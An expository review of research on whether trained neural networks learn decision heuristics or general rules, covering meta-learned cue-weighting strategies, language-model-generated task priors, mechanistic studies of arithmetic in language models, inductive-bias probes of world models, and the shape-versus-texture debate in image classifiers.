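The contests between heuristics and flexible learners used rules that psychologists had already written down. They could show where take-the-best or tallying predicts well, but not whether a learner would arrive at such a rule on its own. In more recent studies, researchers train a network on an environment made up of many small tasks, then examine which strategy it has learned. If they change only the environment and keep the network and training method the same, they can attribute a change in strategy to the environment.

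### Meta-learning

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", adjusts a network's weights across many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones, whereas ordinary training fits the weights to one task. Each task is a short series of examples. The network predicts the answer to each example, then receives the correct answer before predicting the next. Training changes the weights to improve these predictions on average over all the tasks.

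After training, the weights stay fixed, but the network still learns within each new task because its internal activity carries information from earlier examples to later ones. The transformers that Wurgaft and colleagues trained to predict balls drawn from urns learned this way. In theory, a network with enough capacity and training approximates the best possible learner for the tasks it was trained on. Its inductive bias therefore comes largely from those tasks. If the first cue was always the most important during training, the network can favour that cue before seeing any examples of a new task.

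### A limit on the network's description length

In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) used meta-learning to train a recurrent network to choose between two options, each described by four numerical cues. In each task, the network made ten choices and received feedback after each one on which option was better. A linear rule plus noise determined the better option, and the cue weights changed with every task. The network estimated a weight for each cue from the earlier choices and feedback, then based its next choice on the weighted sum.

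Training minimised

$$E\Big[\sum_t -\log p(c_t\mid x_t,\ \text{earlier trials})\Big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\Theta)\,\|\,p(\Theta)\big]$$

The first term is the prediction error, where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the difference between the options on trial *t* and *c<sub>t</sub>* is the correct choice. The second term is a constant, β, times the description length of the network. Training finds a range of workable values *q*(Θ) for the network's parameters Θ, and the KL term measures the information needed to specify that range, starting from a prior *p*(Θ). Parameters that need precise values take more information to specify. Because the prior is weighted towards zero, a large β removes most of the connections.

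Suppose an elaborate network has a prediction error of 4.0 per task and a description length of 300, while a simple one has an error of 4.5 and a length of 100. With β = 0.001, error plus β times length is 4.3 for the elaborate network and 4.6 for the simple one, so training favours the elaborate network. With β = 0.01, the totals are 7.0 and 5.5, so training favours the simple one. A large β has the same effect as a small dataset in Marty and colleagues' formula, where the number of examples determines how much description length matters.

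Binz and colleagues call this method bounded meta-learned inference. The limit applies to the learning procedure stored in the network, not to the rule the network uses in a particular task. The objective does not directly reward one-cue rules or equal weights.

### Three environments and three strategies

The team trained separate networks in three environments. In the first, the cues always appeared in order of importance, but a higher value on a cue could count for or against an option. In the second, a higher value always counted in an option's favour, but the cues appeared in random order. In the third, the order was random and a higher value could count either way.

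To identify a network's strategy, they measured how unevenly it weighted the *d* cues, using the Gini coefficient that economists apply to incomes:

$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |w_i-w_j|}{2d\sum_i w_i}$$

Here each *w* is the absolute value of a cue's weight. Equal weights give 0. With four cues, the maximum is 0.75, reached when one cue has all the weight. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.25.

With β = 0.01, the networks trained on ranked cues had values close to the maximum, so they relied almost entirely on the first cue. With numerical cues, this is practically the same as take-the-best. The networks trained on cues with known directions had values near zero, which amounts to tallying. In the third environment, the values covered the whole range, and the networks gave several cues different weights.

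These results make sense given what a very small network could do in each environment. When the directions of all the cues are known, weighting the cues equally beats guessing even before any feedback arrives, so the network has little to learn. When only the ranking of the cues is known, the network still has to learn a cue's direction, but it can do this for the top-ranked cue alone. When neither is known, a network that always followed the same cue would often be following a weak one.

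Networks trained without a limit on description length (β = 0) leaned towards the same heuristics during the first few trials of a task, but then often shifted to weighting several cues unevenly. The environment therefore determined which heuristic appeared, but the networks adopted it consistently only when their description length was limited.

### Comparison with human choices

Binz and colleagues gave students the same kind of task, presented as a sports competition between aliens. Each student completed 30 tasks of ten choices. The team then compared how well several models explained each student's choices.

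| Information given to participants | Strategy of the bounded network | Best description of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of four cues | One cue | One cue for 23 of 28 |
| Direction of four cues | Equal weights | Equal weights for all 24 |
| Neither, with two cues | Weighted combination | Bounded network for 22 of 27 |

These results strongly support the predictions, especially since earlier studies had found little evidence of heuristics when people could freely see all the cues. Numerical cues made it easier to tell the one-cue rule from the statistically ideal one, which would have taken about four times as many tasks with yes/no cues. But the "ideal" learner in these comparisons did not use the information about ranking or direction, which put it at a disadvantage against the heuristics in the first two experiments.

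The last experiment used two cues because a version with four was too hard. In the four-cue version, only 14 of 23 participants did better than chance, and the bounded network best described only nine of them, so the results did not establish which strategy people used.

In all three experiments, people whose best-fitting β corresponded to a network with a shorter description tended to decide faster. β was therefore related to something beyond the choices used to fit it, although a correlation with speed cannot show that people limit description length in particular.

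### Tasks written by a language model

Binz and colleagues wrote the task distribution themselves and acknowledge that it may not represent the decisions people face outside the laboratory. Real datasets would be a better source, but there are too few for meta-learning. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) had a language model, Claude 2, write the tasks instead.

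The researchers first prompted a language model for the names of features and categories, such as sodium, fat and protein for sorting foods into healthy and unhealthy. A second prompt requested labeled numerical examples. They generated about 10,000 tasks for each of three sizes and trained small transformers on them. They call the result ecologically rational meta-learned inference, or ERMI.

The researchers checked the tasks by comparing them with 28 real classification datasets, each reduced to four features, and with the kind of artificial task that psychologists usually generate from a random linear rule.

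| Property | Real datasets | Tasks from Claude 2 | Artificial linear tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy of a linear classifier | about 75% | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| Average correlation between features | 0.21 | 0.11 | none |
| Unevenness of feature weights (Gini) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Share that are linear | most | most | all |

The generated tasks are as noisy as the real ones. Their features overlap more than those of the artificial tasks, and fewer of them matter, but on both measures the generated tasks are only about halfway between the artificial tasks and the real datasets. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the team reduced each real dataset to the four features that individually predicted the label best, and such features are often correlated with one another.

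A more demanding test used 23 real datasets, with 30 training examples and four features each. ERMI, trained on the generated tasks, averaged 70.95% accuracy. TabPFN, a much larger network trained on artificial tables, scored 70.51%, and XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, scored 70.17%. These differences are too small to separate the methods. But networks of ERMI's size did worse when trained on artificial tasks, by about 3.5 points for nonlinear tasks and 10 points for linear ones. The generated tasks therefore contain some useful structure that the artificial ones lack.

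### Results on 15 human experiments

In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 15 experiments on people. The experiments covered learning categories, learning numerical relationships, and choosing between two options.

The category experiments include a classic set of six rules for sorting shapes that differ in size, colour and form. Type 1 depends on one feature, and type 2 depends on a combination of two, like a parity rule. Types 3 to 5 combine a simple rule with exceptions, and type 6 requires people to memorise every item. The table shows average error rates.

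| Learner | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Type 5 | Type 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 12.1% | 20.5% |
| ERMI | 5.9% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 8.9% | 11.7% |
| Network trained on artificial linear tasks | 6.9% | 40.9% | 24.0% | 14.3% | 28.8% | 42.0% |

ERMI was much closer to people than the network trained on linear tasks, which did very poorly on type 2. Type 1 was the easiest and type 6 the hardest for both ERMI and people. Type 2 is clearly easier than types 3 to 5 for people, but it was not for ERMI, so Jagadish and colleagues' claim that ERMI ranked the six types as people do is only partly true.

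The team also estimated what share of people each model describes best. In a repeat of the experiment with the first four types, ERMI best described 43% of people, and an older Bayesian model of categorisation best described 41%. In a second category experiment, ERMI had 32%, compared with 24% for a model that classifies new items by their similarity to remembered ones. ERMI's lead was narrow in both experiments, and it did not best describe a majority in either.

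For numerical relationships, ERMI was compared with only one other model, a similar network trained on functions from a prior written by researchers. When people drew curves through scattered points, ERMI predicted the curves with a squared error of 0.017, compared with 0.026 for the other network. Where the curves extended beyond the points, the errors were 0.022 and 0.042.

ERMI's lead was larger for choices between two options. It best described an estimated 73% of people in Binz and colleagues' two-cue experiment and 63% in the four-cue version. The other models were the one-cue rule, equal weighting, an ordinary neural network and a meta-learned network without a complexity limit. The comparison left out the bounded network, which best described the same data in the original study. Many people in the four-cue version were close to guessing, so ERMI's better fit there is weak evidence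 about the strategy they used.

Claude 2 itself was a worse model of people than ERMI. In the classic category experiment, it learned most of the rules within three blocks, and type 2 was harder for it than types 3 to 5. ERMI also learned faster than people. In one experiment, after two blocks, it generalised to new items in a way that people did only after 16 or more. Jagadish and colleagues suggest that a limit on computation, like the one in the bounded network, could close part of this gap.

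### How well the tasks represent a natural environment

The argument that people are adapted to their environment depends on the generated tasks resembling that environment. For categories, the evidence for this resemblance is the comparison with 28 datasets. For numerical relationships, the team reports a similar pattern with 60 real regression datasets. About 75% of the generated functions were linear, and most of these had a positive slope.

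For choices between options, Jagadish and colleagues compared the generated tasks only with one another. They prompted Claude 2 to list features in order of importance, to use features that raise the target value, or to do neither. The first feature was the most predictive in 52% of tasks with the ranking prompt, compared with 44% without that instruction. With the direction prompt, 92% of features had a positive direction, compared with 79% without it. The prompts shifted the environment, but the ranking was weak, and these comparisons don't show that the tasks resemble real decisions. Şimşek's measurements of dominance in 51 natural datasets could have been one benchmark for that.

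The results also depend on which language model writes the tasks. In early tests, GPT-4 often drew feature values evenly from a range and labelled them with simple formulas. The team rejected it because its tasks were too similar to the artificial ones. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it means they chose the model partly because its tasks had the statistics they expected. They later found that Llama 3.1 could produce decision tasks of similar quality to Claude 2's.

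A language model may generate tasks that match real data on a few statistics but still reflect people's mistaken beliefs about the world, because it learns from what people write. If people overestimate how often two quantities rise together, the tasks may contain the same error. A network trained on those tasks would then resemble people because it had inherited their beliefs, not because both had adapted to the same environment. The comparisons with real data make this less likely for categories and numerical relationships, but not for choices between options.

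### Predicted choices and the rules behind them

Predicting someone's choices perfectly would not show that the person follows a named heuristic, because different rules often lead to the same choice. Şimşek found, for example, that the first differing cue nearly always agreed with a full linear rule. Binz and colleagues' networks also compute a weighted sum of all the cues, whichever strategy their behavior resembles. When one weight is large and the rest are close to zero, the network behaves like the one-cue rule without searching through the cues or stopping early.

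The heuristic labels applied to ERMI are questionable even as descriptions of its behaviour. Jagadish and colleagues report average Gini coefficients of 0.34 for the network trained with ranked features, 0.07 for the one trained with known directions and 0.18 for the one trained with neither. They call the first one-reason decision making. The order is as expected, and 0.07 is close to equal weighting. But 0.34 is less than half of the maximum of 0.75, and four weights drawn at random from a normal distribution would average about 0.3. The network trained with ranked features was therefore still using several cues. This agrees with Binz and colleagues' finding that networks without a complexity limit do not settle on a single cue, and the weak ranking in the generated tasks also reduced the benefit of relying on one.

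## Tests of whether sequence models learn heuristics or general rules

A model that adds numbers correctly may have learned a procedure for addition or many narrow rules that together cover most sums. Its answers often fit both descriptions, just as people's choices often fit several decision rules. To find out which it learned, researchers trace the computation inside the model, or train it briefly on a new task and examine how it extrapolates from a few examples. They have used both methods on sequence models, which predict the next item in a text, a game or a series of measurements.

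### The "bag of heuristics" in arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined the internal computations of four language models as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. None had extra training in arithmetic. Each treats numbers up to some limit as single tokens, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step rather than digit by digit.

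The team found the relevant parts by activation patching. They ran a model on one problem, replaced the output of one component with its output on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, and feedforward layers in the second half of the network produced the answer. These parts alone accounted for 96% of the model's performance. Patching single neurons narrowed the search to about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the total) for each operation.

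The team plotted a neuron's activity for every pair of numbers to find out what it does. One neuron is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the tokens for numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers in the pair is even or falls within a certain range. A program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

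No single neuron gives the answer. Each one raises the scores of many candidates, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Suppose that four rules respond to 36 + 59 and that each adds one point to every number it favours. (The rules and points are invented.)

| Rule | 85 | 94 | 95 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum is between 80 and 99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The sum is between 90 and 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
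| Even plus odd gives an odd number | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Last digits 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Only 95 gets all four points. Without the odd-number rule, 95 still wins by three points to two. Without the last-digit rule, it ties with 91, 93, 97 and 99.

The real models were similarly robust to losing one rule. When the team switched off every neuron of one heuristic type, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number from heuristics that did not apply. More heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but on the problems it got wrong they added slightly less to the correct answer's score.

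Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between an algorithm and memorisation. Memorising each sum separately would take far more neurons than the model uses, since there are about half a million additions of whole numbers with sums up to 1,000 and only 3,200 neurons in the set the team analysed. In Pythia, the heuristics built up gradually over training, and the team found no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism. The study's program could only find rules that someone had thought of, because people defined the patterns in advance. Models that split numbers into single digits might work differently.

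### Clocks and parallel paths

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied almost the same models and found a more regular mechanism. They used GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, and sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Inside these models, the representation of a number *a* has one part that grows steadily with *a* and others that go round in circles:

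$$B(a)=\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big],\qquad T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

A line combined with a circle makes a helix. Each circle works like a clock dial, so 36 and 59 can be added by adding their angles. On the dial with a period of 10, each unit is 36°, so the last digits 6 and 9 are at 216° and 324°. These add up to 540°, the same position as 180°, or 5. On the dial with a period of 100, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These add up to 342°, or 95. Each unit on this dial is only 3.6°, so a small error could change the answer by several units, but the period-10 dial could then correct the last digit.

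Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by replacing the real representation in GPT-J with a fitted helix. Inserting the fitted helix raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real representation. They also found that feedforward layers 14 to 18 mostly build a helix for the sum, and feedforward layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

They could not find the step that combines two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses an identity such as

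$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

but they did not manage to isolate this calculation. They also acknowledge that the clock method may be one of several in the same model, and the helix for the sum explained less of the behaviour of Llama3.1-8B than of the other two.

These two accounts are closer than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers has a period of 2, one that responds to a last digit has a period of 10, and one that responds to a range could be responding to the steady part or the slow dial. The important neurons in GPT-J did follow these periods. Nikankin and colleagues may therefore have catalogued how individual neurons respond to a structure that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe as a whole, although according to the 2024 paper, periodic features are only part of the mechanism. Much of the remaining disagreement is about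 whether to call the combination an algorithm.

The mechanism a model learns also depends on how it is set up. *Assign and Add* (2026) found that neurons in a small model trained on modular addition matched a periodic formula almost perfectly. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), circular representations appear when a model must write its answer as several tokens, because each token then requires a sum modulo 1,000. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the optimiser affects which representation the model learns.

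Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in October 2024, computes 36 + 59. They first approximated the model with a more readable replacement that has 30 million features. They then traced how the features influenced one another and checked the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

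A trace of a language model adding 36 and 59 showed two parallel paths. One combines "near 36" with "near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92. The other uses a stored fact, that last digits of 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which does not match the trace.

The stored fact about 6 and 9 is a very narrow rule, but the model applies it in many contexts besides arithmetic prompts. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the end of an interval, and in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The year before that journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

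Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Some parts of an arithmetic mechanism are also less flexible. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the attention paths that carry the numbers in plain sums were not enough for word problems or computer code.

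### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Let *r* be the number in each quantity and *s* the size of its unit. The first quantity is larger if this margin is positive:

$$M=(\log r_1-\log r_2)+(\log s_1-\log s_2)$$

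In base-10 logarithms, the numbers here contribute +1.96 and the units −2, so the margin is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models did well when the margin was large in either direction and much worse when it was close to zero.

A model that added the two differences exactly would always be right, but the models seemed to use them more crudely. In close calls between metric lengths, 76% of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences was explained by which side had the larger number and which had the larger unit, while the exact margin explained 2%. When the metric units differ in a close call, the larger number always comes with the smaller unit, so a model that favours either cue makes systematic errors.

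The team also altered the model's internal representations. Changing the parts that encode the difference in numbers and the difference in units moved the answers as predicted more often than changing the parts that encode the two lengths on a common scale. But changing the common-scale parts also worked better than chance. The model may therefore use both a heuristic and exact computation, and Sasaki and colleagues reject only the idea that it relies solely on converting the units first.

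The interventions provide little evidence about how crudely the model combines the cues, because the team calculated the predicted answers by adding the two differences exactly. The evidence for a heuristic comes mainly from the close calls.

### The inductive bias probe

Tracing a computation inside a model requires some idea of what to look for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) avoid this requirement by studying a model's inductive bias, which they infer from how it extrapolates from a few examples. A model that has learned how a domain works should favour functions that depend on the domain's true state, such as the position of the pieces in a game.

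Their inductive bias probe starts with a pretrained model and many small artificial datasets. In the simplest version, each dataset gives every state a random label, 0 or 1. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset and record its predictions for other inputs. If φ(*x*) is the true state of input *x*, and *m̂<sub>D</sub>(x)* is the prediction after fine-tuning on dataset *D*, the two scores are

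$$\text{R-IB}=P\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big]$$

R-IB measures whether the model gives the same prediction for inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different predictions for inputs in different states.

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and makes three moves.

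| Input | Moves | Final position |
|---|---|---|
| A | stay, right, stay | 2 |
| B | stay, stay, right | 2 |
| C | right, right, stay | 3 |
| D | right, stay, right | 3 |

The learner sees labels only for A and D. The scores below are averages over the four ways to label positions 2 and 3. For simplicity, the scores include A and D, whereas the real probe uses only inputs the model has not seen in fine-tuning.

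| What the learner uses | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Final position | 1 | 0.5 |
| Last move | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Which moves are legal next | 1 | 0 |

The learner that uses the final position always gives A and B the same prediction. It can't score above 0.5 on D-IB, because random labelling gives both positions the same label half the time. (The published scores use a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.) The learner that uses the last move groups A with C and B with D. The last learner treats all four inputs alike, because a walker at position 2 or 3 can move left, move right or stay. It scores perfectly on R-IB, so the probe needs both scores.

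### Orbits, Othello and walks on a line

For their main test, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team then fine-tuned the transformer on 100 datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. After this, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

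They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best described the transformer's force predictions, separately for five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which leaves out the distance and one of the masses. When the team repeated the procedure with a model that received the true state as its input, the program recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

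The other tests used walks on a line and games of Othello, in which two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board. The models were pretrained only on lists of moves. Their top predictions were then legal every time on a line of five positions and at least about 90% of the time in Othello. The table compares a transformer with an LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time.

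| Model | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, not pretrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Pretraining clearly helped the LSTM on the line. The pretrained models scored high when the line had only two positions, and their scores fell as the number of positions grew. In Othello, pretraining left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, so the transformer became more likely to treat different boards alike.

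Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group states by which moves are legal next. When they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct Othello boards, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one. Across all the models in both domains, predictions were more alike for different states with the same legal moves than for states with different legal moves.

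This grouping fits the pretraining environment well, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next move. It becomes a shortcut when a task requires the whole board, such as deciding which player has more pieces. Models with better probe scores did better on new tasks of that kind.

### Objections to the orbit result

Newton's mechanics may not be the only good model of an orbit. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified a problem with the original design by Vafa and colleagues, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started each bin with a random code. The transformer had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, and it never fully did. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training, which made the predictions more stable.

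They then varied how many past positions the transformer could use. With two, they could read the gravitational force from its internal activity almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.999). This fits Newtonian mechanics, in which the current and previous positions are enough to work out the next one if the time steps are short. With 100, they could read the force less precisely, but the shape of the orbit almost perfectly. That transformer seems to have fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued it, as Kepler's laws would suggest. It made better long-range predictions than the one that used forces.

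The ellipse is therefore the better rule for continuing orbits from noisy data. Liu and colleagues still prefer the force law because they expect it to work in situations unlike the training data. That is plausible, since an ellipse would be little help if a passing star disturbed the planet, but they offer it as speculation and did not test it.

As a second objection, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning damages the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the pretrained transformer unchanged and fitted a linear readout to its internal activity. The readout's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces in 50 new test sets. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and Internò and colleagues think such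 narrow data led the transformer to discard information about speed and distance.

The readout shows that the transformer contained rough information about force, with estimates off by about 25% on average. Vafa and colleagues had anticipated this kind of argument, pointing out that many different quantities may be readable from the same activity, so a readout can't show which ones the model uses. The two results are compatible, since the pretrained transformer held usable information about force and fine-tuning on narrow data failed to use it. That failure matters to someone who plans to fine-tune a model, whatever its cause.

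In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found that agents controlling simulated machines could also earn high rewards even though their internal models predicted the consequences of their actions poorly. When one type of agent had learned from images, making it plan with its internal model alone sharply reduced its reward on two of three tasks. The parts of the agent trained directly on reward had been compensating for the bad predictions.

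### Narrow training and broad skills

The models in Vafa and colleagues' main experiments were small and trained on only one kind of data. The orbit transformer was trained on coordinates alone, whereas large language models are also trained on physics textbooks that state Newton's law. The results are good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning a general rule, but they don't show how often larger models with more varied training learn one.

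Changing the training can also lead a small model to learn a general rule. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. In randomly generated problems, statements that appear more often are more likely to be provable, so a model can do fairly well by counting how often the statement appears. They added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which reduced the correlation between this count and the answer from 0.43 to 0.08. They also trained the models to write out proofs.

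With enough layers, the models answered directly almost as well as when they wrote out the steps, even on larger problems and problems with a different structure. They still needed to write out the steps for proofs longer than those in training.

A collection of narrow rules can also produce a general skill. Schoolchildren add numbers of any length with a memorised table of one-digit sums and a rule for carrying. Each entry in the table ignores most of the problem, so it is a heuristic by Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier's definition, but the whole procedure uses every digit and is exact. How general a model's skill is depends on how the model combines its rules and whether it can reuse them. The stored fact about 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku is as narrow as an entry in that table, but the model used it for sums, astronomical tables and publication dates. In contrast, rules about ranges up to 1,000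 help with a ten-digit sum only if another part of the model can break the sum into smaller ones.

None of these experiments sets a limit on what the systems of late 2026 can do. Most of them examined answers that a model gives in a single step or a few words, while current systems can write out long chains of reasoning and check them. For example, a system can write a mathematical proof in the language of Lean, a program that checks every logical step. A proof that passes is sound even if the system used heuristics to find every line.

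## Cue use in models trained on real images and text

Researchers who plant cues choose the training data, but those who study a model already trained on a large collection of photographs or web text can control only the test. They can alter a photograph, swap an X-ray or change one word of a question, then see whether the model's answer changes. A long dispute over whether image networks recognise objects by shape or texture shows how much the conclusion depends on the design of the test.

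### Images whose shape and texture conflict

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have shape but little texture. That could be because such pictures look unlike anything in ImageNet, so the team made 1,280 images that look more natural. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

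People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Of their answers that matched either cue, 95.9% matched the shape. This share, called the shape bias, was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% across the four networks.

Texture is a valid cue in ImageNet. A version of ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full network. Repainting every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting meant that texture no longer predicted the label. On these images, the patch network scored 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture alone can't explain the reliance on texture.

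*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) traced part of the preference for texture to routine training choices. Developers usually train on random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. A small crop of a cat may show fur but no outline, so cropping makes shape a less reliable cue in the training images. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Combining larger random crops with colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2%.

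Along with weakening the network's texture preference, that combination lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.6% to 71.1% and raised accuracy on hand-drawn sketches from 22.4% to 30.5%. Hermann and colleagues also trained networks to classify images with conflicting shape and texture by one cue or the other, and found that the networks learned shape at least as easily as texture.

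### Suppressing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects that the conflict images favour texture. Style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, and the texture often includes colours and pieces of outline. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

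They instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and measured the loss of accuracy. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into square tiles and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

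| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 depended most on local shape. Modern training greatly reduced that dependence without changing the architecture. CLIP was very close to people on every measure. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture.

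### Why the two tests disagree

A conflict test measures which cue wins when two cues point to different answers, whereas a suppression test measures how well the model performs without one of them. The same model can favour texture in the first test and depend on shape in the second. An invented model, for example, adds up points for each category. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, shape adds 3 points for "cat" and fur adds 2, so removing shape loses more points than removing fur. In a conflict image that combines a cat's shape with elephant skin, the skin also covers the background, so texture adds 4 points for "elephant" and outweighs the 3 for shape.

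| Image | Points for "cat" | Points for the strongest other category | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 2.5 | cat |
| Cat without its texture | 3 | 2.5 | cat |
| Cat without its shape | 2 | 2.5 | wrong |
| Cat shape covered in elephant skin | 3 | 4 | elephant |

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) identify other problems with the conflict score in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. When they allowed all of ImageNet's labels as answers, networks on average matched the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. The shape bias therefore leaves out about three-quarters of the images. It is also a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. People also often disagreed about the textures. Their agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement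 and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Suppression has a different weakness, which is that it may remove more of one cue than another. Suppose texture adds 3 points to the right category, shape adds 2, and the strongest wrong category has 3.2. The model still answers correctly after a filter removes half the texture, which leaves 3.5 points, but it fails after shuffling removes all the shape, which leaves 3. Shape then looks more important than texture, although it contributes less.

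Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to correct for this. They describe every image with a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculate *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

$$SDI=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

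If *J* falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. The study compared blurring, which weakens texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape.

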